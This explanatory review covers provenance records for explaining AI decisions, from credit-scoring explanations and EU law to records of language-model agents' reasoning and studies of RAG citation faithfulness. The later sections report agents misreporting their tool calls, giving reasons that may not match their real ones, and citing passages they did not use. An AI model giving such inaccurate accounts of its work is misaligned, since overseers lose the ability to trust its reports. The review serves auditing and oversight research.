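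The graph's main purpose is to make existing explanation methods faster. One of these, *individual conditional expectation* (ICE), produces a feature attribution by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would take more than 30 hours for a document classifier with over 50,000 input features. Most of that work is unnecessary, because changing one word alters only a small part of the calculation. PXAI recomputes only the values that depend on the changed input and feed into the output.

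PXAI reduced the running time by about five orders of magnitude for the document classifier, a probabilistic model that breaks a problem into small groups of related variables. The gain was much smaller for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 2 to 10 layers on a credit-scoring task with 46 inputs. Almost every input in such a network affects almost every later value, so there was little to skip and the full graph gave no real speed-up. Removing the connections that mattered least to the output and to its sensitivity to the inputs made the explanations at most four times faster, after a one-off search for those connections. Keeping the record also made the network take at least 40% longer to run.

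The shortened graph gave a similar explanation in the one credit case the researchers show, in which a customer with nine loans had received a "Poor" score. After they removed half of the connections, the three most influential inputs were unchanged and five of the top six were still on the list.

PXAI was more revealing when the model's inputs had clear meanings. In another test, a system misidentified a church in a picture as a barn. The record showed that the system's answers depended heavily on a table of word similarities, in which "cross" was closer to "barn" (0.301) than to "church" (0.097). A developer could see at once that these figures made no sense. Raising the figure for "church" to 0.497, with smaller changes to three other similarities, moved the system towards the right answer.

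Inside a neural network, by contrast, the intermediate values have no such meanings, so the graph is little more readable than Sheh and Monteath's printout of weights and activations. Zhang and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They aimed to speed up existing explanation methods, so their explanations keep the weaknesses of those methods. For example, a one-at-a-time test on the *Lady Ada* would suggest that none of the sources or steps mattered, because the conclusion would still hold if any single one were removed.

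PXAI is also unsuited to large language models. The 2024 version kept the whole graph in memory and could not use the parallel processing that these models rely on. Developers also had to add the recording commands to their own code.

### When the record misleads

Friedman and colleagues assume that every program records its work soundly, completely and at the right level of detail. They warn that if a program does not, the refutations and confidence scores become unusable or, worse, misleading. They would therefore admit a program to the system only if it met these conditions.

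An incomplete record can be especially deceptive because it may show no sign of error. Suppose the journalist at Shipping News International had found the ship's position on a website that displays transponder signals, and whoever wrote the Twitter post had copied the journalist. All three routes would then depend on the ship's own report, so removing self-reported data should leave the conclusion unsupported. But if the record began with the published texts, the software would show two routes still supporting it. The analyst would then be more confident in the conclusion, even though the check had not removed all the self-reported data.

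What a provenance record can show also depends on its level of detail. Friedman and colleagues record named-entity recognition as a single step, so an analyst can learn that the conclusion depended on it but not why the software classified "Lady Ada" as a ship rather than a person. Recording every operation inside the software might not help, because the graph would soon become too large to read. Friedman and colleagues say their display would need to filter the record of a large machine-learning system, for instance by showing only the items that most affect confidence.

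It is also unclear how much analysts would benefit. Friedman and colleagues had not yet tested their system with users, and called such a study an important next step. In *CrowdTrace*, Li, Belghith and colleagues (2021) tested a different provenance tool with users and reported that it was effective for checking and refining analysis that many online workers had done in small pieces. This is encouraging, but it does not show that people would make better judgements with environments or confidence scores.

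Friedman and colleagues also caution that their graphs are not necessarily explanations, although they contain the structure needed to answer how, why and what-if questions. The title of their later paper, *Provenance as a Substrate for Human Sensemaking and Explanation of Machine Collaborators* (2021), similarly presents the record as material from which someone still has to make an explanation.

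## How is a record turned into an explanation that a person can follow?

When a bank refuses a credit card application, the record of its decision may link dozens of items, such as past payments, old addresses, an electoral-roll entry, a credit score, and the companies and programs that supplied them. The applicant wants a few sentences, so someone has to decide what to leave out and how to word the rest. Either choice can mislead the applicant even if the record is correct. Researchers have tried writing the sentences in advance, generating a narrative from the graph of linked items, summarising the recorded steps at a higher level, and letting the reader ask questions.

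### Sentences written in advance

The group behind the loan demonstration later developed a general method that starts with the explanation and works back to the record. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, divide the work into three phases. Legal or business experts list every explanation the organisation owes, engineers build software to produce them, and the people who run or use the system check the results. The researchers carried out the engineering phase for a simulated bank that refuses a credit card application.

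Item cs-1b on the experts' list comes from the data-protection rules on automated decisions. It requires the bank to tell the applicant that a program made the decision and which main data the program used. The expert also writes a model answer, which says that an automated scoring system considered the application form and a credit score from a credit referencing agency.

The engineers use such model answers to work out what the record must contain. The wording stays the same, but the score and the agency differ between applicants, so the software has to find them in the record. The engineers then write *provenance templates*, which are pieces of a PROV graph with blanks. One template links an electoral-roll entry to the company that supplied it, without naming either. When the bank processes an application, its software logs the missing names and values, and another program fills in the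 blanks to complete the graph for that decision.

Every graph comes from the same templates, so one query works on all of them. In Huynh and colleagues' example, the query starts at the decision and follows the derivation links back, through any number of steps, to collect all the credit records. The results go into an *explanation plan*, a sentence stored as a grammatical tree with gaps. This plan has the verb "impact", the noun phrase "credit score" and a gap for the list of records. A dictionary turns each type of record into a phrase and chooses "your" for the applicant or "their" for the bank's staff. The applicant might read that her credit score "was impacted by" her salary and a late payment, with a record number after each.

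This explanation is easy to follow, and the applicant can look up both records to check whether they are correct. However, the query established only that the decision derives from these records. The engineer who wrote the plan chose the word "impacted", which implies that they also changed the score. If the scoring model had given the salary no weight, the software would still have printed the same sentence, as long as the record listed the salary as an input. The applicant also cannot tell whether her salary raised or lowered the score.

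Huynh and colleagues do not claim to explain how the model works internally. They suggest adding feature attribution results to the record, so that a query could pick out the influential inputs. They also suggest rerunning a decision with different facts and comparing the two records, which could show the applicant whether a higher salary would have helped. They decided against having a language model write the sentences, because a legally required explanation must be precise and must not mislead, and language models sometimes produce false statements.

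The evaluation measured how much work the method takes. The credit card needed 34 sentences, which took about six and a half hours each, including time spent finishing the software. A local authority's allocation of school places needed 12, which took about two hours each. Both time figures are rough, because three of the paper's authors did the engineering and estimated the hours from the dates of their first and last saved changes.

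The engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because a sentence they were writing needed a fact that was not in the record. This is a good reason to settle the explanations before designing the record. A lender that designs the record first may discover the gap only when an applicant asks a question, and by then the missing fact may be gone.

Huynh and colleagues also asked eight people from a credit referencing agency and four from a school admissions team whether the explanations were useful, and report that the feedback was overwhelmingly positive. These people handle such decisions at work, so they probably needed the explanations less than an applicant or a parent would. Their opinions do not show whether a reader could use the explanations to spot a wrong decision.

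### Narratives generated from the graph

Planned sentences answer only the questions that someone thought of beforehand. This suits a bank, which makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, better than a military operator whose situation keeps changing. In *But Why? Generating Narratives Using Provenance* (in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, 2018), Wark, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues describe Allied IMPACT (AIM), a system that lets one such operator supervise more than a dozen autonomous vehicles. In their example, an intelligence report changes, AIM suggests that the operator reconsider what an aircraft is doing, and the operator needs to know why.

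One component of AIM records the messages between the other components in PROV. To explain the suggestion, a program starts at the reassessment task and follows the links back to whatever influenced it, directly or indirectly. It arranges what it finds in a tree based on *Rhetorical Structure Theory*, which describes how the parts of a text relate to one another. A central part, the *nucleus*, has *satellites* that prepare for it, give background, elaborate on it, continue it or conclude it. Each further level of the tree adds information about the people, programs and reports behind the suggestion.

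The program then prunes the tree using a model of what the operator needs to know, what information AIM has already given her and how busy she is. An animated presenter narrates what remains, while the display lists the activities in order and highlights the places involved on a map.

With this method, nobody has to write a plan for each sentence or specify in advance how AIM's components depend on one another. But the program cannot determine which influence matters most. It arranges influences by how many links separate them from the task, and the cause of a bad suggestion may be many links away, as with the faulty sensor at the start of a long chain of companies. If the pruning removes that part of the tree, the operator will hear a coherent and accurate explanation that omits what she most needed to know. Wark and colleagues demonstrate the method on the one case and do not report a test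 with operators.

### Summaries of a data pipeline

People determine much of an AI system's behaviour before it makes any decision, when they select data, clean them and train a model. The code may be the only trace of this work. In *Data journeys*, Daga and Groth (2024) set out to describe such code at a level that people can understand. A *data journey* is a layered description of what happens to the data, with links to the code and files involved. Daga and Groth defined a vocabulary for these descriptions and extracted data journeys from a collection of Python notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) on the data-science site Kaggle. They found that turning the code into a graph first worked better than using models that relied on the code alone.

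Suppose forty lines of a lender's code fill in missing ages, remove duplicate applicants and convert incomes to one currency. A summary could show them as a single step called "preparation", and a reader would open the code only if that step seemed relevant. This would make a long pipeline easier to follow, but it could also hide a fault. If one of the lines deleted every applicant without a credit history, "preparation" would still be an accurate name, so it would not alert the reader to the deletion.

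A description extracted from code shows what the program should do whenever it runs, whereas a provenance record shows what happened in a particular run, including which version of a file the program used. Daga and Groth end with a survey of users about the challenges and opportunities of data journeys, which can help developers decide what to build but does not test whether anyone understood a pipeline better.

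### Explanation as a conversation

All of these methods rely on a guess about what the reader wants to know, whereas a teacher can find out from a student's questions. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025) adopt the idea that the two sides of a conversation *co-construct* an explanation. ICEE had already offered users follow-up questions, but it took its answers from stored goals and conditions. In the newer system, the ENEXA explanation chatbot, a language model writes the answers.

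The chatbot explains the results of *class expression learning*, in which a program receives examples of things that do and do not belong to a category and learns a description that separates them. In one case, the category is "Oscar-winning actor", and the examples include Leonardo DiCaprio and Meryl Streep, who belong to it, and Keanu Reeves and Harrison Ford, who do not. When a user asks a question, the software adds the conversation so far to the language model's prompt, along with provenance information about the data sources and the procedure that extracted the examples from them.

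The language model can give as much detail as the user prefers and add background from its training, such as how this kind of learning works. Kalo and colleagues consider this mixture of recorded information and background knowledge a strength. However, a user who sees only the finished answer cannot tell which parts came from the record and which the model added.

In one published dialogue, the user asks about an actor who was nominated for an Oscar but never won. The chatbot answers that this actor would be outside the category because only winning counts, and points to Reeves and Ford. Anyone could have worked out this sensible answer from the category's name. But many descriptions would separate those four actors, including some that have nothing to do with Oscars. If the program had learned one of these, the chatbot could have given the same answer and been wrong about the program. It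 would have supplied a plausible reason from general knowledge, as Nisbett and Wilson think their shoppers did.

The user then asks about an actor who won an Oscar for something other than acting. The chatbot first says that, according to the information it has, the category covers awards for acting. It then admits that this information does not cover how to treat other awards, so its first statement was at least partly a guess. This answer is still better than the previous one, because a user who reads to the end can see that the record does not settle the question. A designer could try to show the limits of the record in every answer, for instance by having the software link each statement to an item in the record and mark any statement without a link. The user could then check whether the chatbot had interpreted the linked items correctly, which the links alone would not prove.

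### A test without people

Kalo and colleagues tested the chatbot on simulated users. They prompted a language model to play six personas: an AI engineer, a business strategist, a curious citizen, a data sceptic, a domain expert and a specialist in knowledge graphs. The simulated users asked about ten class expressions in three-turn conversations. A separate language model then scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

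Average scores for correctness ranged from 4.2 for the business strategist to 5.0 for the curious citizen and the data sceptic. Averages were lower for engagement (3.2 to 4.0) and depth (3.0 to 4.0). The differences between personas are too small to mean much, especially since the published averages and spreads fit five scores per persona rather than ten.

Even perfect scores would not show that the chatbot helps people understand the program, because the judge rated the text of the conversation and nobody tested what the user could do afterwards. An experimenter could measure understanding by asking people who had used the chatbot whether the program would put a new actor in the category, then comparing their answers with those of people who had not used it.

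A simulated user cannot take a person's place in such an experiment. The language model that plays the curious citizen was trained on a vast amount of text, probably including explanations of machine learning, and instructing it to act like a beginner does not undo that training. It may produce a beginner's questions without sharing a beginner's confusion. If it predicted the program's behaviour correctly, the experimenter could not tell whether it had needed the explanation to do so.

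The judge may also rely on the same general knowledge as the chatbot, and would then accept its answer about the nominated actor. Kalo and colleagues cite research in which language-model judges often agreed with human experts about the quality of conversations, but experts who only read a conversation can also mistake a plausible answer for a faithful one. The researchers say that their personas do not necessarily substitute for real human behaviour, and they want to find out whether the scores correspond to results in actual use. They chose simulation because they could not feasibly recruit every kind of user for every kind of task. Simulation is a reasonable and inexpensive way to find bad conversations before recruiting anyone.

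There is some evidence that people benefit from controlling which parts of an explanation they see. In *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, from the same 2018 workshop, Vered, Howe and colleagues compared two ways of showing people a program's reasoning. One presented information in a fixed order, from the program's inputs to its inferences and then its predictions, while the other let people choose which information to see. Choosing reduced people's workload, which is a benefit. It also increased their trust in the program without changing their performance, so the extra trust is less clearly a benefit.

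### People who inherited a record

Block, Esmaeili and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies*, gave people different summaries of the same record and observed how they used them. The record described a human analyst's work rather than an AI system's, so the experiment is about how people use provenance in general. Each participant had 30 minutes to take over a half-finished investigation into whether illegal arms dealers had spread a mysterious disease. The evidence was a set of 103 fictional documents, only 16 of them relevant.

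A researcher had acted out the earlier analysis, opening 15 documents and reaching a conclusion that was only partly correct. All the participants received the earlier analyst's notes. The experimenters divided them into three groups of 12:

- The *control* group received only the notes.
- The *coverage* group also saw a list of countries, with bars showing how many of the documents about each one the analyst had read.
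- The *history* group instead saw the analyst's searches and highlighted passages in order, divided into 11 segments.

The experimenters scored each participant's written conclusion for accuracy, detail, the depth of the connections it drew and whether it recognised the earlier analyst's mistakes. They found no systematic differences between the groups. This is weak evidence that the summaries made no difference, because the groups were small and people wrote their conclusions in very different ways. Block and colleagues acknowledge that their measures were too coarse to capture meaningful differences.

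The groups did differ in confidence, which the researchers judged from how much people hedged when answering in an interview. Only 3 of the 12 people in the history group were highly confident, compared with 17 of the 24 in the other two groups. The overall difference was statistically significant, but follow-up tests did not show which groups differed.

The history group also worked less independently. Compared with the control group, a significantly smaller share of the documents they opened were ones the earlier analyst had not read. They opened a median of 28.5 documents, against 41.5 in the control group, and often said in interviews that they felt overwhelmed. Block and colleagues conclude that the history added to the task, because people had to make sense of the analyst's work as well as the documents. The coverage group behaved much like the control group, so the shorter summary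 avoided this problem but brought no clear benefit.

Low confidence may have been justified, because the participants had inherited a partly wrong conclusion, and someone who had seen how the analyst reached it might have had good reason to hesitate. We can't tell from the experiment, because the written conclusions did not show who was right to be confident. The participants were also students who rated their data analysis ability at about 3 out of 10, and an experienced analyst might have coped better with the longer record.

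### What the law asks for

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in the case of the refused phone contract, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), also known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the explanation to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". A complete provenance graph would probably fail this test for most customers.

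The customer must also be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings* (2025). A provenance record is well suited to showing this. If the company believes that the information includes a trade secret, it must refer the matter to an authority or court rather than withhold the information. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

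The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the German scoring company SCHUFA. Having an employee sign off on the score therefore does not necessarily exempt a lender from the rule.

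Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken", under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

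It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions do not include the chapter that contains Article 86. But the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services, including credit assessment. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation already applies, even though the classification rules it depends on are not yet in effect.

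If Article 86 applied to a refusal like the one in the loan demonstration, the lender could use the system's provenance record to explain its role. To cover the main elements of the decision, the lender would also have to give the loan officer's reason for refusing, which the record lacked.

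## What must be recorded to explain what a language-model agent did?

While a language-model agent is working, engineers have to save whatever they will need to explain its actions later. The agent may work overnight with nobody watching, and the activations behind its decisions are usually gone once it finishes. If a loan officer leaves a reason out of the record, someone can still ask the officer. Engineers can give the agent's saved text back to the model and ask for an explanation, but the model then has little to go on that another reader of the text would lack.

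*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that diagnoses database faults. A ticket reports that programs cannot connect to a payments database, which runs on three servers. The agent looks up the database's name in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and gets three addresses. It then checks each server's *listener*, the program that accepts connections, and finds that the third one is down. It drops its original plan, examines that server and concludes that the server ran out of memory.

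An engineer reviewing the case might ask what the agent did, what its diagnosis depended on, or why it took each step. Answering each question requires a different kind of record.

### Actions and what they depended on

An *execution trace* lists, in order, the messages the model received and wrote, the tools it called and their results. Commercial monitoring products already collect such traces. Many agents also save *checkpoints*, copies of their state after each step, so they can resume after a crash. With either record, the engineer can see that the agent checked the listeners and what it found.

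A provenance graph shows *causal lineage*. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV standard to language-model agents. Its example is a metal 3D printer that builds a part layer by layer. A physics model predicts the consequences of different settings for the next layer, another program scores them, and an agent that uses GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so an error could spread through the part.

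PROV-AGENT adds AI agents as a subtype of PROV's agents. It also records each tool run and each model call, including the call's prompt, response and model settings. PROV's relations connect these items. For example, a tool run *was informed by* the model call that led to it. Developers add a short marker to each tool's code and send model calls through a wrapper, and the software then captures this information.

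If the agent makes a strange choice at layer 2, an engineer can follow the links back to the prompt and response, and from there to the scores and sensor readings. The engineer can also follow the links forward to the later layers that the choice affected. A separate log of prompts would not connect the prompts to the rest of the printing process.

However, the links show only what went into each choice. Because every choice uses the previous one, tracing back from layer 1,000 would return all 999 earlier choices, most of which may have had nothing to do with the fault. One of the example queries is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a choice, but it can return only the text the model wrote. The evaluation was also preliminary. Souza and colleagues demonstrated five queries on a workflow that imitated the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation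 was still under development.

### The reasons the agent gave

*Reasoning provenance* is Vispute and Kadam's term for a structured record of why an agent took each step. Their format for it, the Agent Execution Record (AER), has fields for the agent's intent, its observation, its inference and the version of the plan it was following. For the listener check, the fields contain roughly the following:

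- *Intent*: check the listeners on all the servers to find the one that is failing.
- *Observation*: the third server's listener is down, which explains the failed connections.
- *Inference*: this is the immediate cause but not the root cause, so investigate that server.
- *Plan*: version 1, which the agent replaces after this step.

The AER stores the tool's output alongside these fields. It also saves the new plan with a pointer to the step that prompted it, and a verdict that lists the supporting evidence and the explanations the agent rejected. Since every investigation uses the same fields, a company could search thousands at once to find out how often the agent changes its plan after the first step, or how often experts disagree with it when it reports a confidence below 0.7.

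A reader can also use the record to find weak reasoning. In the published example, a DNS lookup returned three addresses, and the agent's observation stated that all three were responding, which a lookup does not test. The agent then cited this step in its verdict to reject a network fault, on the grounds that all the servers were reachable. Its original plan had included a network check, but it dropped the check when it changed plans. The example is probably simplified, and the diagnosis may still be right. But a reader could not have found the mistake from the agent's observation alone, so the record needs to keep the tool's output next to the observation.

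### Could someone work out the reasons later?

Developers have to prompt the agent to fill in the extra fields. This is worth doing only if engineers could not get the same information from what the software already saves. Vispute and Kadam define the *computational state* after step *k* as

*S*ₖ = (*M*ₖ, *C*ₖ, *T*ₖ)

where *M* is the message history so far, *C* is the set of values that the agent's software stores and *T* is the record of tool calls. They define reasoning provenance at the same step as

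*R*ₖ = (*I*ₖ, *O*ₖ, *N*ₖ, *P*ₖ)

for the intent, observation, inference and plan. They argue that nobody can, in general, faithfully rebuild *R* from *S* in a form that allows comparison across runs.

The main argument compares two runs of the database investigation in which the agent makes identical tool calls with different intents. In one run, the agent checks the listeners because it is working through the system layer by layer, and in the other because it noticed the letters "TNS" in an error message. Two further difficulties are that the tool's output does not include the agent's interpretation of it, and that the agent may not write down how a finding changes its strategy, or may word it differently every time.

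The argument is sound for tool calls, since the same call can serve many purposes. But Vispute and Kadam say the two runs also produce identical *states*, which they define to include the message history. They explicitly assume that the full text of every model response is available. If one agent wrote that it was going layer by layer and the other wrote that it had seen "TNS", the histories would differ, and a person or program could see the difference.

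If neither agent wrote down a reason, the states could be identical. An AER would have made each agent write one, but this would not show that the written reason caused the check. The agent that reacted to "TNS" might have written that it was going layer by layer, which sounds more methodical.

The argument therefore supports the narrower claim that Vispute and Kadam formally make, which is that reasons collected in fixed fields are easier to compare than reasons extracted from thousands of differently worded responses. They do not claim that reconstruction is logically impossible. Easier comparison could be a considerable practical advantage for a company with hundreds of investigations a day.

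Some information is lost if nobody saves it at the time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, gives the example of a stored item that an agent retrieved before acting. If the software did not record the connection between the item and the action, an auditor can see what the item contains now but can only guess whether it caused the action.

Recording a reason early could also make it more credible, because an agent that states its intent before the tool runs cannot adjust it to fit the result. A reader could not check this timing in the published AER example, which puts the intent, the tool call and the observation in one entry without separate times. Keeping an AER may also change the agent's behaviour somewhat, because the model continues from the reasons it has just written. Vispute and Kadam say that asking for reasons often improves the model's responses.

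### Checking the agent's account

Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the intent, observation and inference fields are the agent's self-reports and may not match its real reasons. They reply that doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reports, and both professions rely on them. This comparison supports keeping the record, but not believing every reason in it. The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules, for example, often could not justify rules that they followed every day.

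The other reply is to check the agent's actions independently. One program sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response. Others log the commands the agent runs and the files it creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the investigation, another program compares the logs with the AER and calculates a *fidelity score* between 0 and 1. It looks for actions that the agent left out, made up, or recorded with a different tool name or inputs.

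For example, an agent might report that it searched Montreal when its request to the tool specified Ashburn. An engineer could find the mismatch by comparing the report with the logged request, but could not tell from the logs whether the agent intended to search Montreal and sent the wrong input, or intended to search Ashburn and misreported it. Either way, the engineer would know not to trust a conclusion about Montreal that relied on this search.

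The logs can also show whether an agent that said it would rule out a DNS fault actually ran a DNS check. But they could not distinguish the two runs that checked the listeners, because both agents did what they said they would do. Both would get a perfect score even if one had given a false reason.

Testing the reason would require an experiment. An engineer could remove "TNS" from the error message, keep everything else the same and run the agent again several times. If it usually no longer checked the listeners at that point, the letters probably influenced its choice. Researchers have used similar tests to check whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. Developers could perhaps adapt the AER's *mock replay*, which gives a different model or prompt the tool outputs saved from an earlier investigation.

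Vispute and Kadam published their proposal in March 2026, before they had finished validating it. They planned to replay 50 incidents, have experts rate the stated intent of 50 steps, and test whether higher confidence went with more expert agreement, but reported no results for any of these. Their estimate that an AER takes up 25 to 130 kilobytes, compared with about 560 for checkpoints, comes from an idealised ten-step investigation.

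This information also has no common format. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, few formats cover an agent's reasoning, tool calls, memory, messages to other agents and final claims together. An engineer may therefore have to combine several records to follow one decision.

### Which documents did the answer depend on?

Many agents answer questions with *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. In many systems the model writes the citations along with the answer, so they are self-reports rather than provenance records. The execution trace shows which passages the model received, but not which ones it used.

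*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany could write this from memory and then cite a passage that supports it, which the paper calls *post-rationalisation*. A reader who opened the passage would see that it supports the statement, but could not tell whether the model had used it.

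A direct way to test for causal effect is *ablation*, which means removing a document, generating the answer again and measuring the change. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a system that can do this for each document in turn. The ideal measure would compare the probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs with and without the document:

Influence(*r*) = *D*ₖₗ( *p*(· | *q*, *R*) ‖ *p*(· | *q*, *R* without *r*) )

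Here *q* is the question, *R* is the set of retrieved documents and *r* is the document removed. *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The software that ran their model did not provide these probabilities, so they used a substitute:

*φ*(*r*) = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations)

Each change is scored from 0, if nothing differs, to 1, if nothing is shared. The substitute can miss real influence. Faizan and Alharthi give a case in which the probability of the chosen word falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but the model still chooses that word, so the answer's score does not change.

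Faizan and Alharthi ran a model with 3 billion parameters (weights) on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from two documents. The model received ten documents per question and could cite at most two. It answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, and its citations scored 71.55% for agreement with the documents that HotpotQA lists as necessary. The model therefore often cited the right documents and still got the answer wrong. Neither figure measures the documents' influence on the answer, because they switched off ablation, which would have required eleven answers per question instead of one.

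Their evidence about influence comes from a single question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited the two right documents. The ablation results were much less tidy:

| | Influential | Less influential |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

Faizan and Alharthi suggest that uncited passages about other American film-makers may have made the model more likely to answer "American". This is possible, but the system's labels are limited evidence of influence. It labels a document influential if its score is at least the median for that question (or a fixed minimum, if that is higher), so half or more of the documents will usually get the label even if their effects are small.

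The average score in this example was 0.97 out of 1. If that is the average for all ten documents, none can have scored below about 0.65, including the cited document labelled as having weak influence. Removing almost any document changed nearly all of the wording. Since the score compares words, some of the changes may be rephrasing that left the conclusion the same. The example shows that a perfect citation score is weak evidence about influence, but it doesn't show how often the two diverge.

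### Changing a fact instead of removing it

Removing a document is also a poor way to find out where a claim came from. As with the *Lady Ada*, the answer may not change if several passages give the same date, or if the model can produce the date from its training alone.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) instead took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original value, they concluded that it had answered from memory. They discarded cases where the model gave neither value or both.

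The experiment covered six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 800 questions per condition. The models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that the test could decide. In the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims made from memory still had a citation, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages, so a citation did not help distinguish the two.

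The usual automatic check, which uses another model to assess whether the passages support the claim, did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from memory. Removing passages one at a time did only slightly better, scoring between 0.541 and 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The rates depend on how far the researchers shifted the date. For the model with 14 billion parameters, the rate was 8.5% with a shift of 2 to 5 years and 17.6% with a shift of 120 to 200 years. A model that had used the original passage might still reject an absurd date, and the test would count its answer as coming from memory, so the smaller shift seems to give the more reliable rate. The test also works only for claims that contain a number, and Abbas and colleagues did not include the largest commercial models.

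An auditor cannot conclude that a model ignored its sources just because it can answer without them. One model could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when it was given altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases.

Developers can also use such interventions to improve a system. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that helps investigators sort alerts about possible money laundering. One test removed an important piece of evidence and measured whether the model revised its reasons and citations. On this measure of faithfulness, the system scored 0.57 with retrieval alone and 0.76 in a fuller version that checked its explanations against altered cases.

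### Citations that follow the wording

A citation can be unfaithful even when the answer came from one of the passages. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who played the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They took the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from the model's answer, added them to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

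On the three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cited sentences moved to the altered passage. The rate was 2.9% on a set based on other web pages, so a rate from one set may not apply to another.

Wallat and colleagues reported rates of up to 57% from an earlier version of this test, with a different and much larger model. They did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan show that a high rate can be misleading without this baseline. When they added words to a passage that the answer already cited for another statement, the model cited it somewhere in the answer in 79% to 90% of cases. It did so in every case without the added words, so the high rate came entirely from their choice of passages.

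Khan and Bhuyan mention another possible explanation for their result. The altered passage contains the added words, so a model told to answer from the passages might just have been following instructions. This explanation is weak in the Ledger example, where the added fragment doesn't identify the character he plays. The researchers have not checked by hand how often it might apply elsewhere.

The study also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the study would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. This is expected if the reward never depends on the citation. But all the agents received fixed passages, so the experiment does not show how they cite when they search for themselves.

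van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for a cause inside a model with 8 billion parameters. They ran it on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied activations from one run into the other. For a question about the capital of Uganda, replacing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question had not changed. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive.

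van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relied heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and that it may decide whether to cite in parallel with working out the answer. They studied short factual questions in one model, so other models may cite differently. But if citing does work this way, it would help explain why a few copied words can attract a citation.

### Documents the agent never read

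Even faithful citations would not show what the agent overlooked. An agent that researches a question chooses each search based on what it has already found, so an early result can steer it towards more evidence of the same kind. According to *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), such an agent reads a selective sample of documents. Its report as a whole may be misleading even if every citation supports the sentence it accompanies.

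The proposed correction estimates which conclusion each available document supports, including documents the agent did not read, and adjusts for how likely the agent was to select each one. On questions from medical systematic reviews, the correction made the estimated balance of evidence 39.4% less sensitive to a change in the order of the search results. It brought the estimate only 9.2% closer to the average of all the available documents.

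The method needs a record of which documents were available and how likely the agent was to choose each one. The AER deliberately records only the passages that reached the model, rather than everything the agent could have searched. That is enough to find out why an agent made a particular claim, but an auditor who wants to know whether the agent searched fairly also needs the results it passed over.

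### Tracing an answer to the training data

If a model answers from memory, the source is somewhere in its training data, and no record of the agent's work will contain it. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the public training data of the institute's OLMo models for long passages that match a model's answer word for word. A user can open the matching documents to see, for instance, whether the model has repeated a known error.

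An exact match between a model's answer and a training document does not prove that the document influenced the answer. A common sentence may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been missing. The model might also have learned the fact from a text with entirely different wording, such as one in another language, which a search for exact matches would not find.

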